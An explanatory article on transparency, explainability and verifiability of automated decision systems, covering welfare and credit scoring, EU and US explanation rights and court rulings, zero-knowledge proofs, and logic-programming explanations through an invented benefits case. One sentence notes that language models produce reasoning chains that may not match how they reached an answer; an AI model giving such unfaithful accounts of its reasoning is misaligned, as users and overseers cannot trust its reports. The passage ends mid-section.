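# Transparency, explainability and verifiability in autonomous systems: the main proposals compared

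## What the terms mean, with one refused claim as an example

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that makes decisions or takes actions with little or no human supervision. Some are robots, such as driverless cars and delivery drones. Others are programs that refuse credit, suspend drivers from ride-hailing platforms, allot school places or pick welfare recipients for investigation. Their mistakes can endanger people or cost them money, so engineers, lawmakers and campaigners have long asked for systems that people can understand and check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them.

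One proposal for making autonomous systems transparent is to write the rules of a decision in logic, so that a machine can derive each outcome step by step from rules and facts. Other researchers build software agents that act on stated reasons, or add explanations to models fitted to data. Others would allow only models simple enough for a person to read, or would require every system to keep records that outsiders can inspect. For all of these proposals, it matters whether explicit logical rules and facts can explain a decision that affects a person's rights. The answer depends partly on what "explain" means, and researchers have not agreed on their terms.

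### Three properties that come apart

A system is transparent to the extent that the people concerned can find out how it works and why it acted as it did. It is explainable if it, or a method applied to it, can give reasons for a particular decision in terms a given person can follow. It is verifiable if someone can check, by proof, test or record, that it does what its makers or operators claim.

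*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) defines a system as verifiable if a person or a tool can check its correctness against its requirements. This check needs precise requirements, which are often missing. The paper's example is Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to return to the left promptly, but without cutting in on the other vehicle. A learner driver picks up the meaning with practice, but a test program needs distances and speeds.

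Other writers define the terms differently, sometimes in opposite ways. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) adopts a taxonomy with explainability at the top and transparency beneath it. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of research on driverless cars, criticises how people use "transparency" for almost any of the related ideas. Distinguishing the three properties is useful in practice because real systems have one without another.

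A system can be transparent without being explainable. Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by a computed risk of fraud and investigated about a thousand of the highest scorers a year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, the finished model and the data behind it, which the city disclosed by mistake. Hardly anything remained secret from the reporters, but the model passed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees. Each tree was a branching set of up to nine questions and corrected the errors of the trees before it. A recipient could read the whole file and still not know why the score was high. To find out what raised scores, the reporters had to run experiments, such as scoring everyone in the data once as a man and once as a woman and comparing the results.

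A lender can keep its model and code secret and still give an applicant understandable reasons for refusing a loan. In an example from *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026), the reasons are a debt level of 65%, above the lender's limit of 40%, and a monthly income below €2,000.

Such reasons may not be true. Molina calls the match between an explanation and the actual mechanism its fidelity, and points out that only someone who knows the system's internals can judge it. For example, language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, produce readable chains of reasoning that may not correspond to how they arrived at the answer. A user who sees only the text has an explanation but cannot verify it.

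Publishing code does not guarantee verifiability either. In January 2026 the social network X released code for the program that ranks posts in its "For you" feed. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), outsiders could learn a few things from the code, such as that the feed drops posts more than a day old, but they could not reproduce a ranking because X had withheld the trained model, the training data and the weights it gives to different kinds of interaction. Even after a complete release, people could still wonder whether X used the published code in their own case, a doubt that *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) raises about published rules in general.

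Verifiability without transparency sounds like a contradiction, but cryptographers have a tool for it. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, work through the case of a bank that must satisfy an auditor that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model, which the bank wants to keep secret. The steps are roughly these:

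1. The bank computes a digital fingerprint of the model's files and gives it to the auditor. Any change to the files would change the fingerprint.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit and written C.
3. For a given score, the bank proves that it holds secret numbers w (the model's internal weights) for which C(x, w) = y. Here x is the public input to the calculation and y is its public output.
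4. The auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint without ever seeing w.

The auditor now has good evidence about the score, but the loan applicant has learned nothing about the reasons for it. The same case therefore shows verifiability without explainability. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) extends the idea from single outputs to a system's behaviour over time. An owner can prove that a system meets a stated specification without disclosing anything about how it works.

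Such proofs are more practical for small models than for large ones. Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.7 seconds to prove an output of a credit model with 7,800 parameters, and about 0.15 seconds to check the proof. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing proof system took 148 seconds to prove a language model's answer of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the same machine had generated in under a tenth of a second. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers such proofs as a product. Even with faster computers, a proof would cover only the model whose fingerprint the auditor holds. A dishonest bank could run a different model for its customers, and ruling that out takes separate evidence about the live service.

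All checking of this kind compares a system with a specification. Winfield and colleagues associate verification with the question "is this system right?" and validation with "is this the right system?". A benefits program can follow its specification perfectly even if the specification is unlawful. Kroll and colleagues, who advocate cryptographic proof, accept this. Their methods can establish that an office applied the same announced rules to everyone, but they treat the merit of those rules as a separate problem.

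### Who needs to know what

People come to an automated decision with different questions, and an answer that suits one of them may be useless to another.

The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. That person needs the reasons for that decision in ordinary words, with enough detail to spot a wrong or missing fact. In some places the law gives decision subjects a right to an explanation. The operator, meaning the office or company that runs the system, has a broader need, because its staff must be able to predict what the system will do and recognise when it goes wrong. Winfield and colleagues imagine the user of a care robot asking what the robot would do if the user fell down. They also warn that, according to research, explanations can make people over-confident in a model.

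After a collision, an accident investigator wants a timestamped log of what the sensors registered and what commands the machine received and carried out, ideally with its internal decisions and the reasons for them. Aircraft flight recorders are the usual precedent. A regulator mostly looks at the system as a whole, often before anyone uses it, and asks for the specification and test results. Stricter scrutiny may require the source code and, for a system that learned from data, details of where the data came from. A court has to settle a particular dispute, so it needs the investigators' findings in a form that lawyers and expert witnesses can interpret. It may also want to know how carefully the company managed its risks. Unlike the person the decision is about, a court can order the operator to disclose what it has kept secret.

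Most of this list comes from Winfield and colleagues, who identified five groups for a transparency standard of the engineering association IEEE: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and a combined group of lawyers and expert witnesses. They have no separate group for decision subjects, which fits poorly with welfare or credit, where the person refused may never use the system. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, names "affected persons" but groups them with users.

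Decision subjects would need help even if they received everything. Kroll and colleagues argue that most individuals are poorly equipped to review how a computer reached a decision, even when the process is fully open. Some faults also cannot be found in a single file. A person can find a wrong income figure in their own record, but somebody has to compare many records to see that an office treats one group worse than another. Full openness can also expose other people's private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit.

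### Written rules and learned models

How hard it is to meet any of these needs depends a good deal on where the decision rule came from. With a written rule, a person chose the conditions. For example, someone set an income limit of €1,500, and a programmer typed it in.

To build a learned model, developers gather past cases with known outcomes and choose a type of formula with adjustable numbers. A computer, rather than a person, then sets the numbers so that the formula's results match the known outcomes as closely as it can. In Rotterdam the cases were people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The resulting decision function depends on the data as much as on the design, and it will carry over any peculiarities of the old investigations.

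The version of X's feed-ranking code published in 2023 used fixed weights, according to Engadget, so that a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. The 2026 version relies on a language model's estimate of how likely a user is to like or share a post. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, observes that the system's preferences for certain content used to be visible in the code but are now inside the trained model. Ten years earlier, Kroll and colleagues had made the general point that a learned system's source code shows the learning method but not the rule it produced.

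Still, some learned models are legible. In January 2026 CNAF, the French family-benefits fund, began using a new score to choose which claimants' files its staff check for overpayments. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes how the fund built it. Staff had checked 12,000 files drawn at random, and the fund used the results to fit a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. The score estimates the risk that a file contains an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. One of its two component models has only 17 variables. The fund chose this type of formula for readability and published the weights.

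The campaign group La Quadrature du Net went to court over the fund's scoring in October 2024. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the group welcomes the release of the code, which the fund had earlier refused to disclose, and maintains its claim of discrimination. Anyone can now see that receiving the French minimum-income benefit raises a household's score, but the weights do not show whether the fund may lawfully count that against the household.

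### Ana's claim

The following example is invented. Ana applies for income support under this rule:

> An applicant is due support if their income is under €1,500 a month and they have been resident for at least 12 months. Applicants with more than €10,000 in savings are not due support, unless those savings are compensation for an injury.

The second "unless" makes an exception to the first, so savings above the limit do not count against a claim if they are compensation for an injury. Ana's savings are compensation for an injury, but nobody has entered that in her file.

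| Fact about Ana | True value | In the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,400 | Yes |
| Time resident | 14 months | Yes |
| Savings | €12,000 | Yes |
| Savings are compensation for an injury | Yes | No |

So the rule entitles Ana to support, given the true facts. Suppose two offices each decide her claim from the same file. Office A uses a program that runs the written rule, and refuses her claim.

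Office B uses a learned model, which gives each applicant a score:

score = 0.2 + 0.4S + 0.1R + 0.2SR

S is 1 if the applicant's savings exceed €10,000 and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the applicant has been resident for less than 24 months and 0 otherwise. The last term multiplies the two, so it adds 0.2 only when both are 1. Office B refuses any claim that scores above 0.5. Real learned models are far larger; Rotterdam's has 500 trees. This one has two inputs so that a reader can check the sums by hand.

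For Ana, both S and R are 1. Her score is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9, and Office B refuses her claim too.

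## What the law requires when a machine decides about a person

Suppose no official looked at Ana's claim before either office refused it. If she lives in the European Union, her right to learn the reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An operator may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits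 office would normally need a law that authorises the automation.

Article 15 gives people access to the data that others hold about them. Under paragraph 1(h), the subject of an automated decision can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists safeguards for automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Neither article contains the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves, so for years lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed.

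Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), thought that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting the explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. They also observed that Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which tell operators what to disclose around the time they obtain the data. Because this is usually before any decision exists, they argued, the information can only describe how a system works in general. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), objected that the "meaningful information" these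 articles require is meaningful only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

On the narrow reading, Office B would only have to tell Ana that it scores applicants on savings and length of residence, but on the broad reading it would have to tell her why it refused her in particular.

### When a score counts as a decision

In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies credit scores to lenders and other businesses. A score estimates how likely someone is to meet payment commitments. SCHUFA calculates it by placing the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group did.

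A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether producing a score was itself an automated decision.

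If the score was not itself a decision, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank, which had made the decision, could not explain a score whose calculation it did not know. The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the score, provided that the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it. That condition was met because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

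The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it, even if the operator explains the decision well.

The SCHUFA judgment left much room for argument about what "draws strongly" means. A low credit score leads almost automatically to a loan refusal. Rotterdam's fraud score and the French family-benefits fund's score are only used to select people for a check, and selection does not lead as directly to a cut in benefits. The judgment also does not settle whether the selection itself affects people significantly enough.

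### What the operator must explain

The Court addressed what the explanation must contain on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to BAILII's English text of the judgment, a mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her, in essence, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

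In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough, and its decision became final. The bureau still provided nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city rejected her request on the ground that the bureau had done its duty. She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court now had to work out what exactly the bureau should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

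- the personal data used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the bureau's account. She had reason to check it, because the information she had received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the phone company had refused her because it was not good enough.

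The EU court largely ended the old dispute by holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. The court reasoned from the article's purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had proposed. People have a right to state their view and contest the decision, and they cannot use that right properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision. Recital 71 supported this reading but was not its only basis.

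The operator must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data the system used. The description must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the operator must provide it even if the system is complex.

The Court ruled that a company cannot meet these requirements just by sending its algorithm, because neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list, which centres on a formula, would therefore not be a sufficient explanation on its own, though it might help someone check the bureau's work.

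This part of the judgment matters for written rules as well as learned models. A program that applies logical rules can print every step that led to a result, but a printout of several hundred steps would fail the Court's test much as a formula does. Someone has to select the relevant steps and explain them in plain language. Written rules make this easier because the operator can read the conditions that produced the result. With Rotterdam's 500 decision trees, the operator would first have to work out what those conditions were.

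The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Office B could truthfully tell Ana that it would have accepted her claim if her savings had been €10,000 or less. But she would not learn from this that the official rule disregards savings from injury compensation, which she needs to know to show that the refusal was wrong. The Court wrote only that a judge "could" accept such an explanation, and it was discussing credit profiles, where there is often no entitlement to check the result against. A statutory benefit does involve an entitlement, so a court that took the purpose of the right seriously might ask for more.

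Ana can also get part of what she needs by asking for her file. The Court distinguished the explanation of the logic from access to the data, which a different part of Article 15 guarantees so that people can check that their data are correct. Ana will find nothing false in her file. She would notice that a fact is missing only if she knew that the rule has an exception for compensation, so neither the file nor the rule is much use to her without the other.

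### Trade secrets and false explanations

Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A national legislature cannot settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. The two have to be weighed case by case, and the person must still receive something.

The procedure the Court laid down has three steps:

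1. The operator claims that the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data.
2. It gives the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court.
3. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

This also partly answers the Vienna court's worry that a company could make up a reassuring explanation. By using the word "actually", the Court makes fidelity a legal duty, so an account that does not match the real calculation fails, however clear it is. If the real profile differed from the one CK had seen, the bureau would have to explain the difference. But the judgment does not give CK a general right to see other people's scores so that she can test what she has been told. That check falls to the authority or the court, which can see the protected material. A cryptographic proof like the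 one Scaramuzza and colleagues designed for bank auditors might help by confirming that the declared model produced the score.

### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, made it clearer how far these duties reach when it decided four parallel cases about SCHUFA scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals. The court set aside the judgments of the Higher Regional Court of Dresden where they had gone against the company and sent the cases back there for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that day. The full written reasons, however, are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

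*SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the tables that SCHUFA had sent the four claimants. They listed the scores passed to businesses over the previous twelve months, rating levels, probabilities of payment and the types of data used, each with its level of risk. But the claimants wanted to know how the procedure turned these data into a score.

According to the court's written reasons, as reported in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other if a score really determined whether a business would deal with someone. It cannot refuse by claiming in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm. The court in Dresden must now examine whether each score met that condition. The claimants must also reword two parts of their requests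 that the judges found too vague.

It is hard for customers to prove that a score was decisive when they cannot see how the bank made its decision. The judges made this easier for consumers and named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof. According to Hubrig's (2026) commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), a court may now presume that the score was the cause if SCHUFA sent it to a business that refused the contract shortly afterwards.

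Hubrig objects that the same rule denies the deeper explanation to anyone who has not suffered a concrete disadvantage, such as a failed loan application or a lost flat. In Hubrig's view, this reduces a right of self-determination to a means of limiting damage after the event. The restriction does fit the EU court's reasoning, since a score on which nobody has relied is hardly a decision. The Federal Court even questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the company calculates only for consumers themselves. But Hubrig is right that the restriction causes a practical problem, because a person planning to apply for a mortgage can see the stored data and correct mistakes but may have to wait for a refusal before learning how much each item counts.

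### The Uber fine

On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced one of the largest penalties for automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

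The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme submitted to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped both practices. It has appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

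The two violations are separate, which is important when comparing technical proposals. Better notices to drivers would have dealt with the lack of information, but they would not have ensured that a person reviewed a fraud alarm before the account was closed.

### Newer rights that reach beyond full automation

The word "solely" weakens both GDPR provisions. If an official genuinely considers a machine's recommendation before deciding, Article 22 may not apply, and the person affected may also lose the right to an explanation of the logic. Two newer EU laws cover some of these decisions.

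Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates an explicit right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a system on the Act's high-risk list, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, determine admission to schools or evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

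Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the duties for high-risk systems on this list will start on 2 December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July. Article 86 depends on the same list, so it will have little effect before then.

The Act may also treat Ana's two offices differently. It seems clearly to cover Office B's learned model, which evaluates eligibility for a public benefit. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, but includes logic-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. Office A's program, which derives a refusal from written rules, could fit either description. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so Ana's rights under it do not depend on how Office A's software works.

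The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since 20 November 2026. Its Article 18 covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human takes part. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If automated processing played a part, the lender must also disclose that and inform the consumer of the right to a human assessment.

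In Germany a new rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on the same day. It is meant to give scoring a secure legal basis after the EU court's 2023 judgment. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, supported that aim but complained in February that the draft would not achieve it. It objected in particular to a complete ban on using address data. The previous German rule allowed address data if the score did not rest on them alone and the person had been notified.

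### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders that refuse an application to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. It is part of the statute, so it does not depend on regulators' guidance, which is easier to change.

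Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for their decision. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender may simply write "length of residence" without stating that the period was too short.

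An American applicant is told less about the procedure than the EU court requires, but does not have to show that a machine made the decision. The Act also gives no general right to have a human reconsider the application. A lender can produce a short list of true factors relatively easily, even from a complicated model, which may be one reason the duty has lasted so long.

### What an adequate explanation must do

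Taken together, the European sources set the following requirements. American law shares the third, in a weaker form.

1. **Be intelligible.** The person must be able to follow it without training. A formula or a complete record of the steps is not enough.
2. **Identify the data.** The person must learn which of their data the system used.
3. **Be true of this decision.** It must describe the procedure and principles that the operator actually applied to reach this result.
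4. **Show what counted.** For a credit score that decided a contract, the German judgments require the rating of each type of data and the weighing of those ratings against each other.
5. **Support a challenge.** It must tell the person enough to state a view and contest the decision.
6. **Survive a claim of secrecy.** The operator must submit protected details to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

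## Write the rules in logic and show the proof

EU law requires an operator to describe the procedure it actually applied. Researchers who write decision rules in logic can meet this requirement directly, because their programs print the same steps that produced the decision. Nobody needs a separate method to work out the reasons afterwards.

After trying the method on a real statute, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) argued in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that it has other advantages. The rules can follow the layout of the legal text, so a lawyer can compare the two clause by clause. When the law changes, a programmer can often change only the matching rules. Lawmakers can also test a draft law on imaginary cases before they pass it.

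### The British Nationality Act

The British Nationality Act 1981, which came into force on 1 January 1983, sets out who is a British citizen. A group at Imperial College London chose it because it was controversial, it was fairly self-contained, and courts had not yet complicated it with their interpretations. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic without expert legal help. Translating a legal text into rules that a machine can execute is called formalisation. The result had about 500 rules, and about 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

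Every rule has the form

A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

where A is a conclusion and each B is a condition. For example, one rule makes X a British citizen if X was born in the UK after the Act took effect and has a parent Z who was a British citizen at the time. The programming language Prolog runs such rules backwards. To show A, it tries to show each B in turn, using other rules, stored facts or answers from the user.

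One test case concerned Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983. The user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and the program responds with questions. When it asks who Peter's father is, the user can type "why" to see the rule that needs this fact. After some questions about the father, William, the program confirms that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1). Typing "how" then shows the rule that gave this answer and the four conditions the program found to hold, one of which is that Peter acquired citizenship at birth. Typing "how 2" shows the proof of that condition.

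The Act also contains vague terms, such as "good character", which the group did not try to define. The program assumed that they applied and included the assumption in its answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". Where the Act let a minister extend a period from twelve months to six years, the group wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the minister decides to extend it.

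The experiment showed that a student could put a large part of a statute into working logic within two months. The group ran only a limited number of tests and never intended to build a finished system, so the experiment did not show that the program was ready for use.

### Exceptions and missing facts

Legislation often states a general rule and lists the exceptions elsewhere. In a logic program, the general rule gets one more condition, that no exception applies. But a case file rarely contains proof that something is false. Prolog handles this with negation as failure, treating a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This is reasonable under the closed-world assumption, which is that the program has all the relevant rules and facts.

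The nationality program showed how this can go wrong. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. So the baby is a citizen if nobody can prove that the parents did *not* qualify. That sentence contains two negatives, and Sergot and colleagues found that treating both as failures to prove reverses the law:

1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot prove that either of them qualified.
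2. From this failure it concludes that neither parent qualified.
3. It takes that conclusion as proof of the contrary and denies the baby citizenship.

The group rewrote the rule so that a baby with an unknown parent gets citizenship at once. If both parents are known, the program prompts the user for the parents' status.

Robert Kowalski (1989) pointed out in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* that a lawmaker may write only that something is true *if* certain conditions hold, but negation as failure makes the program behave as if the law read "only if". Kowalski, who had worked on the nationality program, proposed requiring programmers to declare when they have given every rule for a condition. The program could then use negation as failure only for that condition.

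### Ana's refusal as a proof tree

The rule that Office A applies to Ana takes five short lines of logic. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and P stands for any person.

```
due_support(P)  :- low_income(P), resident(P), not excluded(P).
low_income(P)   :- income(P, I), I < 1500.
resident(P)     :- months(P, M), M >= 12.
excluded(P)     :- high_savings(P), not compensation(P).
high_savings(P) :- savings(P, S), S > 10000.
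```

Her file supplies three facts:

```
income(ana, 1400).
months(ana, 14).
savings(ana, 12000).
```

Office A asks the program whether `due_support(ana)` holds. The program works backwards from the question:

1. It needs to prove that Ana has a low income and is resident, and it must fail to prove that she is excluded.
2. Her income of €1,400 is under €1,500, and her 14 months of residence are more than the required 12. Both conditions hold.
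3. To find out whether she is excluded, it first checks her savings. They are €12,000, which is over €10,000.
4. It then looks for any fact or rule showing that the savings are compensation. It finds none, so `not compensation(ana)` holds.
5. Ana is therefore excluded. No other rule could give her support, so the answer is no.

Written out as a branching list, these steps form a proof tree, the chain of rules and facts from which the program derived its answer:

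```
There is no evidence that Ana is due support, because
    Ana has a low income, because
        her income is €1,400 a month, and
    Ana is resident, because
        she has lived here for 14 months, and
    Ana is excluded, because
        she has high savings, because
            her savings are €12,000, and
        there is no evidence that her savings are compensation.
```

The mistake enters at the last line. The line is true of the file, but the program treats the missing evidence as showing that the savings were not compensation, when in fact they were. Everything above that line correctly describes Ana's circumstances or follows from the rules.

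The tree is useful to Ana because she can read the line that contains the mistake. That line combines the rule with her file, so she does not have to compare the two herself. She can send in proof of the compensation, and a caseworker can add the fact `compensation(ana)`. The program then fails to prove that she is excluded and grants her claim, without any change to the rules.

The tree shows only the conditions that somebody put into the program, so it doesn't establish that the program is faithful to the law. If the programmer had forgotten the exception for compensation, the tree would look just as tidy, and Ana couldn't tell from it that anything was missing.

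Real refusals can be even simpler than Ana's. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) examines the case of a person living alone in San Diego County who lost CalFresh food benefits. The person had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, for a total of $2,678.41, which was over the $2,082 limit. The reason in the agency's notice had the same form as the legal rule when both were written in logic.

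### Answer sets and s(CASP)

Ordinary Prolog returns only "no" when a query fails, because a failed query leaves no proof to print. It is also poorly suited to rules that leave more than one outcome open. Later systems address both problems.

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a set of rules can have several solutions, called answer sets, or none. In *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) give an example with two rules about donkeys. By the first, an old donkey is sold if it is not a musician. By the second, any donkey that is not sold is a musician. Either outcome is consistent with the rules, so the program has two answer sets.

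The formal test for an answer set starts with a guess. Take the guess that the donkey is sold and is not a musician:

1. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts. The second rule requires that the donkey is not sold, so it goes.
2. Drop the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The first rule now says simply that an old donkey is sold.
3. Work out what follows from the facts and the remaining rules. If the result is exactly the guess, it is an answer set.

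Here the result is that the donkey is sold, so the guess passes. A guess that the donkey is both sold and a musician fails, because step 1 deletes both rules, leaving no rule to support either claim.

Most solvers, the programs that work out what follows from the rules, first replace each variable with every value it could take. They then search for solutions, called answer sets, with techniques that bear little resemblance to human reasoning. The user receives a solution without the reasons for it. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A decision-support system applied to Law* that pure logical inference only establishes whether a decision follows, and that explaining the decision requires an additional module.

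The claim that the derivation is the explanation holds for programs that reason backwards from a question, as Prolog does. With a conventional solver, however, a tool such as xclingo or xASP2 has to build a justification from the finished answer set, and that justification may not follow the steps the solver took. It is still easier to trust than a guess about a learned model, because anyone can check each step against the written rules.

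The system s(CASP) restores the direct connection by running answer set programs backwards. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe how it starts from the query and uses only the rules that bear on it. To prove that something is *not* the case, it automatically creates a "dual" of each rule, which lists the ways the rule can fail. For Ana's claim the duals would look like this:

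```
not due_support(P) :- not low_income(P).
not due_support(P) :- low_income(P), not resident(P).
not due_support(P) :- low_income(P), resident(P), excluded(P).
```

With dual rules, a refusal can be proved directly. The third line applies to Ana, so her tree lists the two conditions she meets before the one that defeats her claim.

When s(CASP) reaches a circle like the donkey's, it counts the negations in it. If the number is even, the rules allow the conclusion as an assumption, and the printed tree marks it as one. If the number is odd, the conclusion would contradict itself, so that line of proof fails.

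Arias, Carro and colleagues show the benefit with a program about Bob, who goes to the opera or stays at home each day, and always stays at home on Mondays. For the query "when does Bob go to the opera?", s(CASP) returns a single answer, any day except Monday. The conventional solver clingo, given a list of the seven days, produces 64 answer sets, one for each combination of plans on the six days other than Monday.

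### School places in Madrid

Some of the law's gaps are deliberate. A statute may leave a choice to an official or contain a term that nobody can define in advance. In *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act Using s(LAW)*, Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built s(LAW) on s(CASP) to handle such cases. They translated each kind of legal provision with a fixed pattern and tested the system on the rules for admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region.

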